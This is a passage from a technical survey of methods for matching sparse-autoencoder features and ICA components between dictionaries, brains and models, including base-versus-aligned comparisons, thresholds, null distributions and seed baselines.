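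*How Pruning Reshapes Features* reports mutual matches as its main result because they are the most conservative of the three. The Hungarian algorithm can be even stricter because it maximises total similarity rather than the number of shared features. Suppose A1 has similarities of 0.75 and 0.60 with B1 and B2, and A2 has similarities of 0.60 and 0.40. A1 and B1 are mutual nearest neighbours, but pairing them leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 1.15, while swapping partners gives 1.20. The algorithm therefore chooses two pairs at 0.60, neither of which passes a threshold of 0.7. Setting every similarity below the threshold to zero before running the algorithm avoids this problem.

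Nearest-neighbour pairing needs far fewer computing resources, because a program can process the similarities in blocks and store only the best match for each feature. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) chose it partly for this reason in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, after checking that the Hungarian algorithm matched almost the same features.

But letting several features share a partner can distort other comparisons. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) paired features from different models and then scored how similarly the two sets were arranged. For whole dictionaries, one-to-one pairs scored slightly higher than nearest-neighbour pairs at many layers and slightly lower at a few. For small groups of features with related meanings, one-to-one pairs scored far higher. The paper's suggested explanation is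 that matching many features to one partner adds noise, which matters more in a small group.

All these rules consider each pair separately. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that a pairing should also preserve structure within each dictionary, so that clusters map to clusters. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the two sets of directions as rows, it looks for the permutation matrix $\Pi$ that maximises

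$$\lVert X^{\top}\Pi Y\rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i,k}\langle x_i,x_k\rangle\,\langle y_{\pi(i)},y_{\pi(k)}\rangle .$$

The right-hand side compares how features $i$ and $k$ relate to each other with how their partners relate. It uses only inner products within each dictionary, so rotating all the directions in one dictionary leaves it unchanged. This would be useful for unrelated models, which have no shared coordinate system. But this quadratic assignment problem is much harder to solve, and the method used finds only an approximate solution.

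### Why a one-to-one pairing needs a threshold

The Hungarian algorithm pairs every feature, even when no good match exists. In the example, it pairs A3 with B3 at a score of only 0.40, mainly because nothing better is available. Without a threshold, two dictionaries of equal size would always match completely.

Some of the pairs in Paulo and Belrose's results are clearly forced. One feature, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, was paired with a feature for short strings of characters inside longer, often non-English words. Their cosine similarity was 0.10. The activations in that experiment have 768 dimensions, and each dictionary has 32,768 features. Even if all the directions were random, a feature's closest match would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.15, so this pairing carries almost no information.

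Forced pairs also tend to change when the similarity measure does. Paulo and Belrose ran the algorithm once on encoder directions and once on decoder directions. The average similarity was 0.72 for features that got the same partner in both runs and 0.33 for those that got different partners.

The usual solution is to apply the threshold after pairing. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) compute the cosine between every pair of decoder directions, pair the directions with the Hungarian algorithm, and label each pair "shared" if its cosine is at least 0.7 and "orphan" otherwise. They divide the number of shared features by the size of the dictionary. Unlike Paulo and Belrose, they do not require the encoder directions to agree, which makes their test easier to pass. The number of new features can vary greatly with the cut-off.

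### Dictionaries of different sizes

When two dictionaries differ in size, pairing their features one to one always leaves some unpaired. *Semantic Convergence* (2025), which compares features across different language models, builds one-to-one pairs greedily and gets only as many pairs as there are features in the smaller dictionary. If a base dictionary had 16,384 features and an aligned dictionary had 65,536, at least 49,152 aligned features would have no partner. Even if alignment training had changed nothing, a researcher who counted these features as new would conclude that it had created 75% of the aligned model's features.

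Nearest-neighbour pairing can handle dictionaries of different sizes, but the larger one often divides the same material more finely, so its features may still lack close counterparts. Training both dictionaries at the same size is better. Even then, one may have more dead features, which are never active. Removing these before pairing makes sense because a dead feature can take a partner from a live one, but it may make the sizes unequal again.

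### Splits and merges

A split occurs when one base feature corresponds to several aligned features, and a merge is the reverse. Since a one-to-one pairing can keep only one of the matches, a split will probably make an aligned feature look new, and a merge will probably make a base feature look lost.

Feature 70149, the chat-only feature for harmful requests, could be a merge of this kind. Suppose the base model had separate features for bombs, poisons and fraud, with directions at right angles to each other, and feature 70149 combined them equally. Its cosine with each would be $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58. At a threshold of 0.7, feature 70149 would count as new and all three base features as lost under every pairing rule. With only two base features, the cosine would be about 0.71, so feature 70149 would count as shared.

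One alternative is to sort features into groups before pairing them. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of posts on Reddit's ChatGPT forum, trained small dictionaries on posts from successive periods and compared their features to identify new topics. It links every two features whose similarity passes a cut-off. Two features linked only to each other are a match, one feature linked to several is a split or a merge, and a feature with no links is unmatched. The Hungarian algorithm is needed only for tangled groups. The example at the start of this section contains one. At a cut-off of 0.7, A2 links to B1, B1 to A1, and A1 to B2.

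This approach keeps splits and merges out of the count of new features, but it still depends on the similarity measure. For example, a merge of three perpendicular features would have no links. A new feature also may not represent a new kind of topic. In one update of the Reddit dictionaries, a feature for Google Bard disappeared and one for Gemini, Bard's new name, appeared.

Another option is to reconstruct a feature from several others. *Convergent Learning* (2015) did this for neurons in separately trained networks, because some neurons had no good one-to-one match. It predicted each neuron's activity from all the neurons in the other network, with an L1 penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. The predictions were nearly as accurate as without the penalty, so one or a few neurons were usually enough. This seems to work less well for SAE features, since Li found that weighted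 sums produced good matches for very few of the low-cosine pairs in image models.

Unlike one-to-one matching, optimal transport lets a feature divide its weight among several partners. Suvorikova and colleagues worked out what it does in an idealised case of absorption. In the earlier example, where a "lion" feature absorbs 20% of the L feature's energy, the optimal plan correctly sends 80% of the L feature's weight to its counterpart and 20% to "lion". This result assumes that no other features are involved, but in a full dictionary thousands of others could also receive some of that weight.

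Transport also forces matches, because the weights in each dictionary add up to 1 and the plan must use all of them. Even a completely new aligned feature therefore receives weight from the base dictionary. Suvorikova and colleagues also define a score for each feature, the share of its weight that goes to partners above a chosen similarity. This score gives a fraction instead of a yes-or-no answer, but it still needs a threshold.

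### Matching features across layers

One of the first uses of one-to-one pairing for SAE features was to follow them through the layers of a single model. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, introduced a method called SAE Match and tested it mainly on Gemma 2 2B, using published dictionaries with about 16,000 features per layer. It looks for the permutation that minimises the total squared distance between decoder directions. Since

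$$\lVert d_i-d_j\rVert^2=\lVert d_i\rVert^2+\lVert d_j\rVert^2-2\langle d_i,d_j\rangle$$

and the lengths contribute the same amount to every permutation, this is the assignment problem with inner products as similarities.

SAE Match also adjusts for differences in scale between layers. Each feature in these dictionaries has an activation threshold $\theta_i$, below which its strength is zero. The model's running vector gets longer from layer to layer, and the thresholds grow with it. SAE Match multiplies each decoder direction by $\theta_i$ and divides the corresponding encoder row and bias by $\theta_i$. The reconstruction stays the same, but the lengths of the decoder directions now reflect each layer's scale. When a language model compared written descriptions of the matched features, it rated more pairs as similar after this adjustment.

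Almost no pairs had the same meaning in the first ten layers, but the share rose after that. Balagansky and colleagues followed features from layers 10, 12 and 20, which stayed recognisable for about five layers. They suggest that early matches failed because the number of features active per token varied between dictionaries, from 59 to 141 in layers 0 to 4. But this number was steady at around 70 in layers 5 to 9, where matches were still rare, so the variation can't be the whole explanation. They also suggest that features in early layers may respond to several unrelated things, which would make their descriptions harder to compare.

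Another test skipped a layer by passing each feature's strength to its match in the next layer's dictionary. From layer 10 on, this did little harm to the model's predictions, but it did no better than skipping the layer and using the previous layer's own reconstruction. The result may therefore mostly reflect how little one layer changes the running vector.

Cao and colleagues used SAE Match as a baseline, listed in their results as "distance between decoder vectors". Between neighbouring layers, it found far fewer similar pairs in Gemma 2 2B than in GPT-2. This doesn't contradict the original result from Balagansky and colleagues, because they used dictionaries for the residual stream, which carries over from one layer to the next, while the Gemma dictionaries in this test described what the MLP adds at each layer.

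Paulo and Belrose raised the more serious objection that the positive results probably depended on a shared random seed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had told them that every dictionary in the Gemma collection started from the same seed. If feature 17 starts with the same random direction at layers 19 and 20, and the two layers have similar activations, training may leave both copies with similar directions. Balagansky and colleagues found that pairing features by number gave much larger distances than SAE Match, so most features probably did not keep the same number across layers. But these distances are averages, so they don't show how many did. Repeating the experiment with different seeds would be a better test.

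*How Pruning Reshapes Features* gives some indirect evidence that shared seeds matter. When its dictionaries came from the same model but different seeds, only 1.1% to 3.9% of features had a mutual match above 0.7, compared with 79% between the original Gemma 2 2B and a version with 30% of its weights removed. The second comparison used seed 0 on both sides. This is a more likely explanation for the gap than pruning, because removing weights should not make two dictionaries more alike than leaving the model unchanged. The paper instead interprets the gap as confirmation that it is measuring real effects of pruning.

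If the dictionaries for a base model and its aligned version used the same seed, they could divide up the activations in similar ways, so fewer features would look new only by chance. But the result would not be comparable with a baseline that used different seeds.

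## Component matching in brain imaging and its use on language models

Researchers who study brain scans faced this matching problem long before anyone extracted features from language models. They usually work with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygenation, an indirect sign of neural activity, in tens of thousands of small volumes of brain called voxels. The scanner repeats the measurement every two seconds or so. The data for person $i$ form a matrix $Y_i$ with one row per time point and one column per voxel, and independent component analysis (ICA) splits it into

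$$Y_i \approx A_iS_i .$$

Each row of $S_i$ is a map of how strongly each voxel takes part in one component. The corresponding column of $A_i$ is that component's time course, meaning its strength at each time point. When a map covers regions that tend to be active together, researchers call the component a network. The terms translate to language models roughly as follows.

| Brain imaging | Language models |
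|---|---|
| Person | Model |
| Voxel | Entry of the activation vector |
| Time point | Token |
| Spatial map | Direction of a component |
| Time course | Scores of a component across tokens |
| Aligning each scan to a standard brain | Shared coordinate system |

The usual fMRI version of ICA makes the maps as independent as possible across voxels, while the language-model version described earlier makes the scores independent across tokens.

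To compare patients with healthy volunteers, a researcher first has to find the same network in each person. This is hard because ICA returns each person's components in an arbitrary order, and running it twice on one scan can give two different sets of components, just as training two SAEs on one model does. Pendse, Borsook and Becerra (2011) explain in *A Simple and Objective Method for Reproducible Resting State Network (RSN) Detection* that if the data are a mixture of independent, non-Gaussian signals, the mixture has only one solution apart from order and scale. But real data may not fit this model, and the algorithm has to estimate independence from limited data. It can also stop at a local optimum that depends on its random start.

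### Matching separate runs

One solution is to run ICA many times and see which components recur. ICASSO does this with resampled data and different random starts, then clusters all the components by similarity. A reliable component forms a tight cluster with a member from nearly every run. Pendse and colleagues point out that the user must choose the number of clusters, and that one cluster can contain two components from the same run. A related method for groups of people, sogICA, can require each member of a cluster to come from a different person, but the user must set a minimum number of people and a maximum distance within a cluster.

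RAICAR (Ranking and Averaging Independent Component Analysis by Reproducibility) builds sets with exactly one component from each run. For $K$ runs with $n$ components each, it works as follows:

1. It computes the correlation between the maps of every two components from different runs, and takes the absolute value because signs are arbitrary.
2. It finds the highest correlation anywhere and uses that pair to start a matched set.
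3. From each remaining run, it adds the component that correlates most strongly with either member of the pair.
4. It removes these components and repeats the process until it has $n$ sets.

Pendse and colleagues then score each set by the average correlation between its members,

$$R = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{a<b}\lvert r_{ab}\rvert ,$$

where $r_{ab}$ is the correlation between the members from runs $a$ and $b$. This is greedy pairing extended to many runs. The Hungarian algorithm could replace it for two runs, but there is no known efficient way to find the best joint assignment for three or more. RAICAR also puts every component in a set, even one with no real counterpart, so it needs a cut-off.

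Ibitoye, Mallas and colleagues (2022), in *The human vestibular cortex*, used RAICAR on scans of 100 people to divide a small brain area involved in balance into subregions. They ran ICA 30 times and used the default correlation cut-off of 0.5. To choose the number of components, they split the people into random halves 50 times and ran ICA on each half with every number of components from 1 to 60. Ten components gave the best match between halves. A researcher could do the same for a language model by splitting the text into halves.

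### A null distribution in place of a fixed cut-off

Pendse and colleagues found that $R$ was much higher for repeated runs on one person than for runs on different people. A fixed cut-off can therefore be lenient in one study and strict in another. They replaced it with an estimate of how high $R$ would be if no component really recurred:

1. Pool the components from all the runs.
2. Shuffle them and deal them out into artificial runs of the original size.
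3. Match the artificial runs with RAICAR and record the scores.
4. Repeat this many times to build up a null distribution.
5. Give each real set a p-value, the share of null scores at least as high as its own.

The shuffling can lower the scores by putting several copies of a network in the same artificial run, where they cannot match each other, and leaving other runs without a copy. But some true counterparts still end up in different runs, which should make the test rather strict. Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that the test can miss borderline components, although they attribute this to differences in noise between the runs.

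They tested the method on scans of 23 volunteers at rest, looking for eight networks well known from earlier research. With one ICA run per person, four of the eight were significantly reproducible and two more narrowly missed the cut-off, with p-values between 0.05 and 0.06. They then ran ICA 50 times, each time on the combined data of a different random group of five people. This time all eight networks were significantly reproducible, along with six less familiar ones. Even with an objective cut-off, then, whether a component counts as reproducible depends on how much data goes into each run.

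The same shuffling would work for features from language models, but it would test only whether two features match better than chance, not whether they are the same. The best match among random directions usually has a low cosine, so a match could be well above chance and still far below the usual threshold of 0.7. A high p-value would not show that alignment training created a feature, because the extraction may be unstable. Pendse and colleagues note that a scanner artefact can be highly reproducible, so a low p-value would not show that a feature is meaningful.

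They also proposed comparing two groups by using RAICAR to match components across both, then computing a separate p-value for each matched component in each group. Only components that were reproducible in both groups would be compared. This guards against differences that come from unstable components, but it also excludes any component that exists in only one group, and those are the components of most interest when comparing a base model with its aligned version.

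### Group ICA and dual regression

Group ICA avoids matching by analyzing everyone's data together. After aligning the scans to a standard brain, researchers use principal component analysis to shrink each person's data along the time dimension. They then stack the results so that the voxels line up, shrink the stack again to the number of components they want, and run ICA once. This gives one set of group maps, $S$.

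Dual regression then estimates each person's own version of these maps in two steps,

$$R_i = Y_iS^{+}, \qquad S_i = R_i^{+}Y_i ,$$

where $^{+}$ marks the pseudo-inverse, which gives the least-squares fit. The first step fits the group maps to the person's data, giving a time course for each component. The second fits those time courses to the same data, giving the person's own maps. Component 7 now corresponds across people because every version of it comes from group map 7.

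Pendse and colleagues object that the individual maps are no longer solutions to an ICA problem, and that a single group analysis cannot show which components would recur in another run. They also call the procedure circular, because researchers fit the group maps to the same data they used to derive them. Researchers can easily fix this by deriving the maps from some participants and applying them to the rest.

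### Templates from earlier studies

Group ICA matches components within one study, but another study will get a different set. Templates avoid this by giving every study the same starting maps. *Path analysis* (Falakshahi, Rokham and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers built the NeuroMark template. They ran group ICA with 100 components on two datasets of healthy people (823 and 1,005 people), matched the two sets of maps, and kept reproducible networks with a correlation of at least 0.4. Five neuroscientists identified and labelled the networks, and the finished template has 53.

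To find these networks in a new person, Duda, Iraji and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability and clinical utility of spatially constrained estimates of intrinsic functional networks*, used a form of ICA with two objectives. If $s$ is the person's estimated map and $S_l$ is template map $l$, the algorithm maximises

$$\tfrac12\big\{\mathbb{E}[G(s)]-\mathbb{E}[G(v)]\big\}^2+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[S_l\,s].$$

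Here $G$ is a fixed nonlinear function and $v$ is a standard Gaussian variable, so the first term rewards maps that are far from Gaussian. The second term rewards maps that resemble the template.

Duda and colleagues found that networks estimated from about three minutes of scanning correlated at 0.85 with those from the full five-minute scan. This probably overstates how reliable short scans are, because the three minutes were part of the five and the algorithm pulled both estimates towards the same template. Using a template also can't add a completely new component, just as running a base model's dictionary on the aligned model can't.

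NeuroMark's cut-off of 0.4 is lower than RAICAR's 0.5, which makes some sense because maps from different people tend to agree less than maps from repeated runs. Both cut-offs are lenient by the standards of SAE research. The correlation between two maps is their cosine after subtracting each map's mean, so 0.5 allows an angle of up to 60 degrees and 0.4 allows up to 66, while the usual threshold for decoder directions allows up to about 46.

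### Where group ICA loses individual differences

Group ICA works best when everyone has similar maps. *Preserving subject variability in group fMRI analysis* (Michael, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) tested how much variation it can tolerate, using simulated scans with known networks. The paper compared it with independent vector analysis (IVA), which keeps each person's data separate but extracts everyone's components together. IVA makes the components within a person as independent as possible, while making components with the same number as dependent as possible across people. This matches components across people without first reducing everyone's data to common maps.

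Most of the simulations had five people with six networks each. When only one network moved, grew or rotated from person to person, group ICA and IVA were both almost perfect. When two networks moved, group ICA worked up to a certain amount of movement and then failed abruptly. In one example, its map of a moving network showed another network more strongly than the right one. It also gave one network the time course of the other, while IVA kept the two separate.

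In another test, one person lacked a network that the other four had. IVA stayed accurate, with errors below 0.06 in the correlations between true and estimated components. Group ICA recovered the maps well, but it still assigned the missing network a time course in that person, with errors of 0.2 to 0.8. Dual regression returns a time course for every group map, even if the person lacks the network. This is a serious weakness for finding what alignment training added, because group ICA could assign the base model a version of a component that only the aligned model has.

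Michael and colleagues also asked for nine components when there were only six networks. Group ICA split the network that varied between people. In the worst case, its map of that network correlated with the true map at only 0.16, compared with 0.99 for IVA. The time courses of group ICA's three extra components correlated with that of the varying network at 0.999, 0.76 and 0.34, so these components could easily be mistaken for related networks. IVA's extra components looked like noise.

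Group ICA and IVA both had trouble with overlapping networks. In one person, two maps had a true correlation of 0.13 and their time courses had almost none. The methods nearly removed the correlation between the maps but introduced a correlation of 0.20 or 0.26 between the time courses. ICA across tokens would probably have the reverse problem. It forces the scores of different components to be uncorrelated, so if a feature for harmful requests and a feature for refusing are active together, the error would be in their directions.

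These simulations suit both methods, because the data are linear mixtures of separate networks with nearly uncorrelated time courses. Michael and colleagues did not test real scans. They found that group ICA gave slightly cleaner maps when people differed little, and they recommend it for mapping the whole group. IVA took more than 16 minutes for 25 people and 25 components, while group ICA took less than a minute. IVA's memory use grows with the number of people, but a comparison of two models would only need enough memory for two.

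### Reserving components for one group

Maneshi, Vahdat and colleagues (2016), in *Validation of Shared and Specific Independent Component Analysis (SSICA) for Between-Group Comparisons*, tested a method designed to find networks that belong to one group. SSICA models the data of the two groups as

$$\begin{bmatrix}X_1\\X_2\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}A_1^{\text{sh}}&A_1^{\text{sp}}&0\\A_2^{\text{sh}}&0&A_2^{\text{sp}}\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}S^{\text{sh}}\\S_1^{\text{sp}}\\S_2^{\text{sp}}\end{bmatrix}.$$

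The maps in $S^{\text{sh}}$ are shared, while those in $S_1^{\text{sp}}$ and $S_2^{\text{sp}}$ are each specific to one group. The zeros mean that a specific component contributes nothing to the other group's data. The algorithm only approximates these zeros, using a constraint that reduces the contributions while it looks for independent components. The user sets a maximum number of specific components for each group, and the algorithm may return fewer. Dedicated feature crosscoders, which reserve part of a dictionary for each model, have a similar layout.

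To test SSICA, Maneshi and colleagues divided resting scans of twelve healthy adults into two groups of six and added artificial networks to one or both groups. The scans therefore had realistic noise, and the researchers knew which networks they had added. SSICA reconstructed the artificial networks more accurately than group ICA, especially when the networks were weak or their position varied between people. It also better distinguished shared networks from those specific to one group.

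The same twelve people also tapped their fingers in time with either visual or auditory cues. Both conditions should share the motor network, while the visual network should be stronger with visual cues and the auditory network with auditory cues. Maneshi and colleagues allowed three specific components per condition, but SSICA found only one for each, covering mainly visual areas for the visual cues and auditory areas for the auditory cues. Standard group ICA found no significant difference in either area. The SSICA result was also stable across 75 runs with different starting points and limits. In these runs, 119 of 120 visual-cue components fell into one cluster, and 94 of 95 auditory-cue components fell into another.

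The true number of specific components is normally unknown, so the simulations also tested SSICA with the wrong number. When each group had two specific networks but SSICA could extract only one, it returned the stronger network about 60% of the time, the weaker one about 10% of the time, and a merger of the two about 30% of the time. A researcher who set the number too low could therefore mistake two changes for one.

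When each group had one specific network but SSICA could extract two, the result depended on how closely the parts of the network varied together. If they varied closely, the second component was noise. If they varied more independently, the second component repeated some of the same regions, and if they varied more independently still, SSICA split the network in two.

Maneshi and colleagues also varied how strong a network was in one group compared with the other. SSICA usually labelled a network specific to one group only if it was at most half as strong in the other. A component labelled specific may therefore still exist in the other group in a weaker form.

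### How splitting can look like a group difference

Splitting can also create a false difference when researchers run ICA separately on each group. If they ask for more components than the data support, ICA can approximate one component by two,

$$a\,s \approx a_1s_1+a_2s_2 ,$$

where $s$ is the original map, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are maps of its parts, and the time courses $a_1$ and $a_2$ are similar. Pendse and colleagues warn that the same number of components may be too many for one group but not for the other. Suppose that ICA returns a network whole in healthy volunteers but as two halves in patients. One-to-one matching would pair the whole network with one half, and the other half would look like a network that only patients have.

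A lower cut-off solves only part of this problem. The $1/\sqrt{n}$ rule for split features also roughly holds for maps whose parts do not overlap, so a network that splits into three equal parts would still match one of them at a cut-off of 0.5. But one-to-one matching would leave the other two unmatched.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Maneshi and colleagues point out that a network may appear in only one group because ICA extracted too few components from the other.

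Pendse and colleagues argue that checking reproducibility can deal with overfitting, because real components should recur across runs and people. This check would remove splits that appear only occasionally, but some splits are stable and may reflect real structure. Researchers have found the default mode network, a widely studied set of brain regions, divided into three smaller networks, which does not necessarily mean that they used too many components. It is therefore also useful to repeat the analysis with different numbers of components. Maneshi and colleagues tried 30, 40 and 50 components on the finger-tapping data and got similar results each time.

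The same risk exists when the two dictionaries are the same size. If alignment training makes a model's activity around refusals more varied, the aligned dictionary may use more features for refusals than the base dictionary does, and some of those features would look new.

### Functional networks in language models

A few researchers have applied these methods to language models. In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) treated a model's MLP outputs like fMRI signals, with each text sample, rather than each model, standing in for a person. They ran ICA on 100 text samples combined, which gave ten template networks, and then ran it separately on each of 100 other samples. They did this for news, Wikipedia articles, mathematics and code.

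They reduced each network to the set of neurons with the largest weights and measured the overlap between two sets by intersection over union,

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\lvert N_1\cap N_2\rvert}{\lvert N_1\cup N_2\rvert}.$$

The study counted two networks as similar if their similarity score was above 0.2, because such pairs looked reasonably alike to the eye. Two networks of 40 neurons would need to share about 13 to reach this score. GPT-2 has 9,216 of these neurons, so two random sets of 40 would share only about 0.2 neurons on average. But most of the neurons in the networks were in the later layers, so random sets are not a realistic comparison. The study also has no null distribution like that of Pendse and colleagues.

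Across the ten templates and four kinds of text, GPT-2 had 2,716 matches, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had 648 and ChatGLM3-6B-base had 19. Liu, Gao and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so that ten components are too few to recover the templates from a short text. This is plausible, but they did not test it by repeating the matching with more components. These differences also aren't evidence of an effect of alignment training, because the models differ in size, developer and training data.

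The networks mattered to the models' performance. Switching off all ten networks in GPT-2, which make up less than 2% of its neurons, cut its accuracy at classifying news from 86% to 56%. Switching off a random 15% of neurons only reduced it to 85%. However, ICA may have picked out neurons with unusually large outputs, so a better test would compare them with other neurons whose outputs are similarly large.

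### Comparing base and aligned models

In *FNF*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) compared base models with their aligned versions, although their aim was to detect copied models. Their method, Functional Network Fingerprint, gives both models the same ten Wikipedia passages and runs a version of group ICA on each model separately, finding 64 networks in each. It averages the activity of each network's most important neurons at every token to get a time course. For every pair of networks, one from each model, it computes the rank correlation between their time courses and averages it over the passages. The final score is the highest of these 4,096 averages.

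| Models compared | Highest correlation |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and its chat version | 0.949 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and its instruct version | 0.958 |
| Llama 2 7B chat and Amber | 0.302 |
| Llama 2 7B chat and OpenLLaMA 7B | 0.206 |

Amber and OpenLLaMA have the same architecture as Llama 2, but their developers trained them from scratch on different data. The large gap is good evidence that at least one network stays recognisable through alignment training. It doesn't show what happened to the other 63, because Liu, Ning and colleagues do not pair the networks one to one or count the unmatched ones. The score would be just as high if alignment training had replaced most of the networks.

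The score is also a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Llama 2 7B chat scored 0.60 against Vicuna, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on 370 million tokens, but 0.83 against Llemma, which had 700 billion tokens of further training. Because the passages came from Wikipedia, the method could also easily miss networks that are active mainly in conversations, such as any that respond to chat markers.

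The cut-offs in these studies of brains and language models measure different things and have different justifications.

| Study | What it compares | Measure | Cut-off | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibitoye and colleagues | Repeated ICA runs | Correlation of maps | 0.5 | Default setting |
| Falakshahi and colleagues | Two groups of people | Correlation of maps | 0.4 | Fixed value |
| Pendse and colleagues | Runs on different people or groups | Average correlation of maps | Varies with the data | Null distribution |
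| Liu, Gao and colleagues | Text samples in one model | Overlap of neuron sets | 0.2 | Visual inspection |
| Liu, Ning and colleagues | Two models | Rank correlation of time courses | 0.5 | Convention for a strong correlation |

The overlap cut-off is the loosest of the three that compare maps. Brain-imaging researchers also use the Dice coefficient, which is twice the size of the overlap divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. An IoU of 0.2 corresponds to a Dice coefficient of 0.33, which is roughly the correlation between the two maps when the sets are small and equal in size.

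Nobody seems to have applied the full group ICA procedure to a base model and its aligned version. This would mean running a single ICA on both models' activations, then using dual regression to estimate each model's own version of every component. Liu and Han's ICA Lens would be a natural starting point, since it adapts ICA to language-model activations and addresses the instability of earlier attempts.

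Matching components between a base model and its aligned version would be easier in some ways than matching them between brains. The two models already share a coordinate system, whereas brain scans must first be aligned to a standard brain. The models can also process exactly the same text, while two people resting in a scanner have unrelated time courses. A researcher could therefore concatenate the two models' activations for each token, $[h^{\text{base}}, h^{\text{aligned}}]$, and run ICA on the combined vectors. Each component would then have one score per token and one direction in each model, as in a crosscoder.

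Testing for a difference would be harder. Studies of patients and volunteers compare the difference between the groups with the variation among people within each group, but here each group has only one model. Resampling the text would show whether a result holds on other passages, but not whether another round of alignment training would produce it again. Testing that would require several aligned versions of the same base model.

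ICA would also give a much coarser picture than an SAE. Functional Network Fingerprint extracted 64 components from each model, and the NeuroMark templates started from 100 per dataset, while the dictionary that contains feature 70149 has more than 70,000 features. With so few components, ICA might find one for harmful requests in general, but probably not one as narrow as feature 20384, which responds to dislike of French people.

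## How many features fail to match when nothing has changed

Two dictionaries can differ even when they come from the same model, because training starts from random weights. A comparison between a base model and its aligned version therefore needs a control: two dictionaries trained on one unchanged model and matched in the same way. The share of features without a match in the control is the same-model baseline. If 65% of features fail to match between the base and aligned models, a baseline of 60% would suggest that differences between training runs account for most of the failures, while a baseline of 5% would suggest that they account for few.

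### Dictionaries that differ only in their seed

Paulo and Belrose ran this control on Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of the model's sixth MLP. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Their strict test applies a cut-off of 0.7 to both the encoder and decoder cosines. Only 42% of the features passed, so the same-model baseline, the share that failed, was 58%. On Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per SAE, 30% passed and the baseline was 70%.

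Training more dictionaries produced surprisingly few additional matches. With nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's features still had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in each new dictionary, only about 1% would still be unmatched after eight ($0.58^8 \approx 0.013$). So some features must reappear in nearly every dictionary and others in almost none.

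Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. Features that appeared in more dictionaries had explanations that scored higher on average, but many that appeared in only one still scored well. For example, one feature responded to definite articles and other words common in formal and legal language, and its explanation scored 0.91 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.27 and responded to punctuation and short connecting words. If the feature's dictionary had come from an aligned model and its partner's from the base model, the feature would have looked like a clear and meaningful addition.

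### Stable and unstable features

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often each feature reappears. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the seed. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a feature whose decoder direction matched it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, about 75% did. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, partly because the encoder directions did not have to match as well. The model and dictionary size also differed.

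A feature counted as stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% were stable and 10% unstable. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They also tended to respond to spelling rather than meaning. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their explanations and in 11% of those for stable features.

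Unstable features also mattered less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of stable or unstable features from the reconstruction, taking four times as many unstable ones to make up for their lower activity. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's next-token predictions.

The directions of unstable features lie mostly in a smaller subspace of the activations, and the subspace from one seed describes the unstable features of another seed well, so these features aren't necessarily just noise. If several true features lie in one plane, a dictionary may describe the plane with many different sets of directions, and each seed may arrive at a different set. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a shared plane. The other 80 reappeared almost every time,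 but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

They acknowledge that this may not explain every unstable feature in a real model. The subspace also has an effective dimension around 60% of the full activation space, so two dictionaries can both cover it and still have few features in common. Still, an aligned feature with no partner may just be a different way of dividing up a region that the base dictionary also covers.

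Stability reveals something that written explanations miss. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, and found that very few features were stable, even though explanations of those features could still score well.

### Why larger dictionaries match less well

Paulo and Belrose found that the share of matching features fell as dictionaries grew. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* found the same pattern in Gemini Embedding 2, a Google model that turns a whole text into a single vector.

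| Features per dictionary | Matched across two seeds | Share matched |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The number of matched features kept growing with dictionary size, and the largest dictionary had many more than the small ones. Their share fell because the number of features without a match grew even faster, from 42 to 14,912.

The paper explains this with what it calls the recovery principle. It assumes that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of "atomic" features, only a few of which are active at a time. Let $p_i$ be the share of texts in which atomic feature $i$ is active. Let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all the features that are not among the $m$ most common. Under further assumptions about the data, a well-trained dictionary of size $m$ with suitable sparsity recovers every feature for which

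$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where $C$ is a constant. Common features should therefore appear in small dictionaries and stay there as the dictionary grows. In the experiments, 72.6% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionary had a match in every one of five larger dictionaries, the largest with 131,072 features. In the larger dictionaries, the more common features were also much more likely to persist. This fits the theory but doesn't prove that atomic features exist, because common features also give an SAE more examples to learn from.

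At the other extreme, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used a dictionary of just 15 features in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, a study of how reasoning models differ from their base models. They trained it on activations averaged over whole sentences, with five different seeds. On average, 93.3% of the features matched, or 14 out of 15. Venhoff and colleagues say this is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure of about 30% because their own dictionary is much smaller. But 15 features can only describe broad kinds of reasoning step, so the result is little reassurance about a dictionary with more than 70,000 features, such as the one containing feature 70149.

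### The effect of the sparsity method

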